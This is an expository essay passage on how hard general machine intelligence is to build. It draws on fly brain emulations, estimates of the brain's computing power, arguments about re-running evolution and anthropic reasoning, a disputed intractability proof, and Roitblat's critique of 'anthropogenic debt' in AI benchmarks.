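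In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected this model to a virtual body. Its video showed a fly walking, rubbing its front feet together and drinking, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The Decoder pointed out that Eon had not released the part that joined the brain to the body, so outsiders couldn't check how much of the behaviour came from the copied wiring.

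Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's neural wiring to the virtual body of a fly, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The trained network had evidently compensated for the wrong brain, so realistic movement alone is poor evidence that anyone has emulated an animal.

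Comparing activity inside the model with activity inside a living animal is a better test. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model that Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented at a neuroscience conference. His team linked each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord behaved much as they do in real flies. Activating those neurons while the digital fly walked forwards made it turn.

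Nothing comparable exists for mammals. The mapped piece of mouse cortex, about a cubic millimetre, is about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and researchers have carefully checked only a small fraction of the neurons in it. The largest human sample is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. Supercomputers have run networks with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons were simplified and the wiring was not copied from a real person.

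These models also provide little evidence about general intelligence because most of them barely learn, if at all. The connections in Shiu's model have fixed strengths, so his virtual fly would respond to sugar the same way every time. Zanichelli and colleagues think that even a minimal emulation should include connections that grow, weaken and disappear with experience. To copy that, researchers would also have to measure how a brain changes, because a map of dead tissue records its connections at only one moment.

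## What the brain says about how hard a general machine is to build

The existence of brains suggests that a general machine is possible, but one could still be too expensive to run or too hard to design. Brains provide fairly direct evidence about running costs. Natural selection also found a design that works, but this may be weaker evidence than it seems about how hard such a machine is to design.

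### The cost of running a brain

An adult brain uses about 20 watts. Over 20 years it uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as a typical British home uses in 16 months. General intelligence therefore doesn't have to use much energy, at least when it runs on neurons. To judge what it would take on a computer, we need to know how much calculation would match the work of neurons.

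In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) considered four ways of estimating the answer and consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (additions, multiplications and similar operations per second) is probably enough to do tasks as well as the brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

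The most direct way to estimate how much computation the brain does is to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. If it takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the brain's computation is equivalent to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Researchers who think that a lot of computation happens inside each neuron's branches give much higher figures.

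Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to start with a part of the nervous system that computers can already imitate and scale up. Hans Moravec estimated in 1998 that a computer would need to run a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would require about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This assumes the brain does as much computation for its size as the retina does.

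Physics may also set an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation erases several bits, the brain can't do the equivalent of much more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. In theory, though, a computer can calculate without erasing anything, so the limit depends on how brains work.

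Carlsmith's last method compares how much information moves between the parts of a brain with how much moves between the parts of a computer. Few people have worked on this method, so it adds little to the other three.

An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do what a brain does, one H100 could do it using 35 times the brain's power. If it takes 10²¹, it would require a million chips and 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station.

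We can compare the computation used for learning in the same way. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10²³ operations in 20 years. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, some 30 times as many, yet GPT-4 scored only 27 per cent on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If the estimate for the brain is right, GPT-4 had enough computation but lacked a design, or a kind of experience, that would have made better use of it. Carlsmith's figures are for a machine that already has the right software, and he warns that writing it may be very hard.

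### Repeating evolution on a computer

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding or aiming at it. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that engineers, who can plan ahead, should therefore be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of this argument. In one, engineers repeat the search by evolving programs on fast computers. In the other, selection's success shows that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably find some way to solve it.

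For the first version, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation a repeat would take. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a computer that had to finish in one year would have to run up to 10⁹ times faster than life. With a simple model that needs 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the total is:

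10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are, although the least demanding model they mention needs about 10³⁴. A million H100s would provide 10²¹, a ten-billionth of even the bottom of their range.

Engineers could skip much of what evolution did. Much of natural selection went into defences against parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Selection favoured intelligence only when the benefits outweighed drawbacks such as a longer childhood and a brain that used more energy, whereas engineers could select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range too wide to show whether there will ever be enough computing power to repeat evolution. The range also leaves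 out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

Today's developers use training methods that calculate which way to adjust each number in a network, instead of trying random changes and keeping the good ones, as evolution does. The computation needed to repeat evolution might therefore be an upper limit on the computation needed to find general intelligence, but only if a repeat was likely to succeed. If Earth was extraordinarily lucky, engineers might have to simulate life on a vast number of planets before one of them produced anything like us.

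### Why our existence says little about the odds

Everyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, and this would be true whether it evolves on most planets with life or on almost none. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

Suppose a trillion planets have life, and we start out thinking it equally likely that intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. If it is easy, it appears on one planet in ten, so there are 100 billion civilisations. If it is hard, it appears on one in a billion, so there are 1,000.

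An astronomer who picked one of these planets at random and found intelligent life on it would have excellent evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the discovery would be 100 million times more likely in the easy case than in the hard one. But we didn't pick Earth at random. Every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether it is one of 100 billion in the easy case or one of 1,000 in the hard case. We were certain to find this either way, so the probabilities should stay at 50 per cent each.

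That reasoning follows the Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats you as a random one of the observers who actually exist. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two with a story about a coin toss. On heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and on tails, he creates a thousand. You are one of these people and know the setup, but you can't see your room number.

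| What you know | Self-sampling only | With self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| You exist | Heads 50% | Heads about 1% |
| Your room is one of the first ten | Heads about 99% | Heads 50% |

In the question about planets, under self-indication, your existence would favour the hypothesis that intelligence is easy by 100 million to one, because there are 100 million times as many civilisations if it is true. The astronomer's discovery favoured it just as strongly.

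However, self-indication also has consequences that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom consider the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if the other evidence favoured this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. That person should also be certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided they initially gave this any chance at all. It would be unwise to rest the case for AI on this assumption alone.

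### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

People who accept only self-sampling can still learn from evidence our existence didn't guarantee. We were bound to find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not in other evolutionary lineages.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories and use tools. So do elephants and crows, though the ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Complex learning and tool use evolved several times from simple beginnings, so their evolution was probably not a fluke.

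In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three possibilities this leaves open: human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, it may be a hard step beyond what crows and chimpanzees have, or the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually good kind of brain to build on. Shulman and Bostrom add that octopus intelligence may be a dead end, as chess programs were for AI. No other species has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence that the last step is hard. The first species to take it might prevent others from following, and humans have already driven many species to extinction.

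The timing is another clue. If someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes, then a lock that normally takes ten or 100 hours must have opened unusually fast. In the successful attempts, the hard locks all take about equally long, and the time left over at the end is about as long as each of them took.

Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years and may remain so for another 1.1 billion. If evolution needed n very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet which completed them all did so in the first 80 per cent of its habitable period, as Earth did, is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21 per cent for seven steps and about 1 per cent for 20, so there were probably only a few. It is very unlikely that two of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But one might have, and the model can't be used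 to estimate how unlikely that step was.

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a gloomier conclusion from the same dates. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. It would be a coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. Carter therefore thought that it usually takes far longer, and that most planets never produce it.

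Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, and so gives the evolutionary argument moderate support. That seems right for abilities like a crow's. The support is much weaker for whatever lets people do algebra, which evolved only once as far as we know. Even if that ability was also easy to evolve, we would need separate evidence that engineers can solve the problems that natural selection solved.

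### A proof that learning from people is intractable

Most developers train their systems on records of what people have written and done. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to have proved that this can't produce human-like intelligence in any realistic amount of time. The paper accepts that thinking may be a kind of computation, but claims that the search for the right program is intractable, meaning that it takes astronomical resources for all but trivially small inputs (*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*). For example, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ when n is 100.

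They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that behaves suitably slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that suit situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 10 out of 100 behaviours are suitable, a random choice is right 10 per cent of the time, and A only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin can shrink as n grows, but not too fast. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time. Most people would expect far more of a human-like machine, so a proof that meeting even these requirements is intractable would be a striking result.

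The proof compares her task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of bits, each labelled yes or no, and are promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which. If Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any data, you could solve this problem by giving it the strings and checking whether the program it found beat guessing. But Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance would mean there are also fast ways to solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. If they are right, Ingenia's method can't exist.

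Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. D is first a record of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn. Records of people playing chess, for instance, follow the rules of chess, and a learner can take advantage of that.

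The mathematics would stay the same if we replaced "human-like behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", yet neural networks learned to label those photographs well in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine could learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues imply that it matters that the distribution D isn't completely arbitrary, since it has to be quick to sample. He replies that this requirement excludes too little. A computer can quickly produce pairs of texts and their secure hashes, but nobody could learn to predict the hashes, and human behavior isn't like that.

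A defender could answer that people can follow any procedure, including calculating a hash by hand. Guerzhoy doubts that they can follow arbitrary procedures in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and learning becomes easier if the data include what they write down. Somebody has also already written code for most of the procedures that people do follow, and a machine could learn from that code.

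*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, dismisses such results more broadly, arguing that complexity theory is mainly about exact and fully general solutions. The objection about full generality applies here, but the one about exactness doesn't, because Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance.

Children also pose a difficulty for the theorem's conclusion, because they learn to behave like people from far less data than Ingenia has. Human behaviour must therefore be learnable by a learner that starts with the right assumptions. Neerlandistiek (2024) reports that van Rooij and colleagues presented their theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The researchers could reply that natural selection gave children the right assumptions and that engineers have no practical way to find them.

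If brains start with suitable assumptions, natural selection had to find them. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then either the problems that computer scientists believe are intractable have fast solutions, or we exist because of an exponentially unlikely event. In the second case, our luck would be hidden from us because we could only observe a world where the event happened. It is simpler to suppose that the task is tractable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved this, and nobody has shown that today's networks start with suitable assumptions.

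### Who structures the problem?

Herbert Roitblat makes a less mathematical argument that machines are further from general intelligence than their results suggest. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) says that current models carry "anthropogenic debt" because people do the difficult parts for them. People choose the problem, the training data, the network's structure, the measure of success and the prompt, and the model only adjusts its parameters to fit. Roitblat compares the model to a runner who drives most of a marathon and then walks over the finish line.

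Roitblat is especially doubtful that models can solve insight problems, which require a new way of looking at the question. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Someone could try arrangements for years, but it can't be done, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners are the same colour. Roitblat accepts that models can repeat solutions like this from their training data, but he predicted that they would be unable to solve insight problems that nobody had solved before.

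Early results on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions, partly fitted Roitblat's account, because Claude Opus 4.6 needed the Duke team's harness to do well on a variant of one game. By September 2026 the account fitted less well, because GPT-6 Astra was doing the kind of structuring that Roitblat says people have to do. It worked out the private games with a harness that wasn't designed for them, and built its own planners when it was free to write programs.

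Mathematics is a more direct test of Roitblat's prediction about insight. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system, solved a problem about factorials posed by Paul Erdős that had no known published solution. The mathematician Terence Tao said they did this more or less autonomously, but noted that similar results with similar proofs already existed. The solution wasn't available to copy, so the line between repeating known answers and finding new ones is less sharp than Roitblat suggested, although he could say that finding it took little insight.

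Roitblat also argues that success never reveals how a machine succeeded, because it could have memorised the answers. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, similarly complain that leaked test data, badly made tests and deliberate optimisation have compromised prominent benchmarks. These are good reasons to distrust a particular score, but success at a private game or an unsolved problem is still informative, because memorised answers are little help there.

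People also get help similar to the human help on Roitblat's list. Natural selection provided the structure of their brains, and teachers choose most of the problems that students solve. Even Grigori Perelman got his question from other mathematicians. But people as a group came up with those questions, and a machine that replaced them would have to do the same.

Astra's games and the Erdős problem had definite answers, but many of the problems Roitblat has in mind do not. To protect Venice from the sea, for example, someone has to decide whether to raise the city, build barriers or concentrate on cutting carbon emissions, and it may take decades to find out whether the choice was good. Developers can't easily train or test a machine on problems like that, because they have no quick way to mark its answers.
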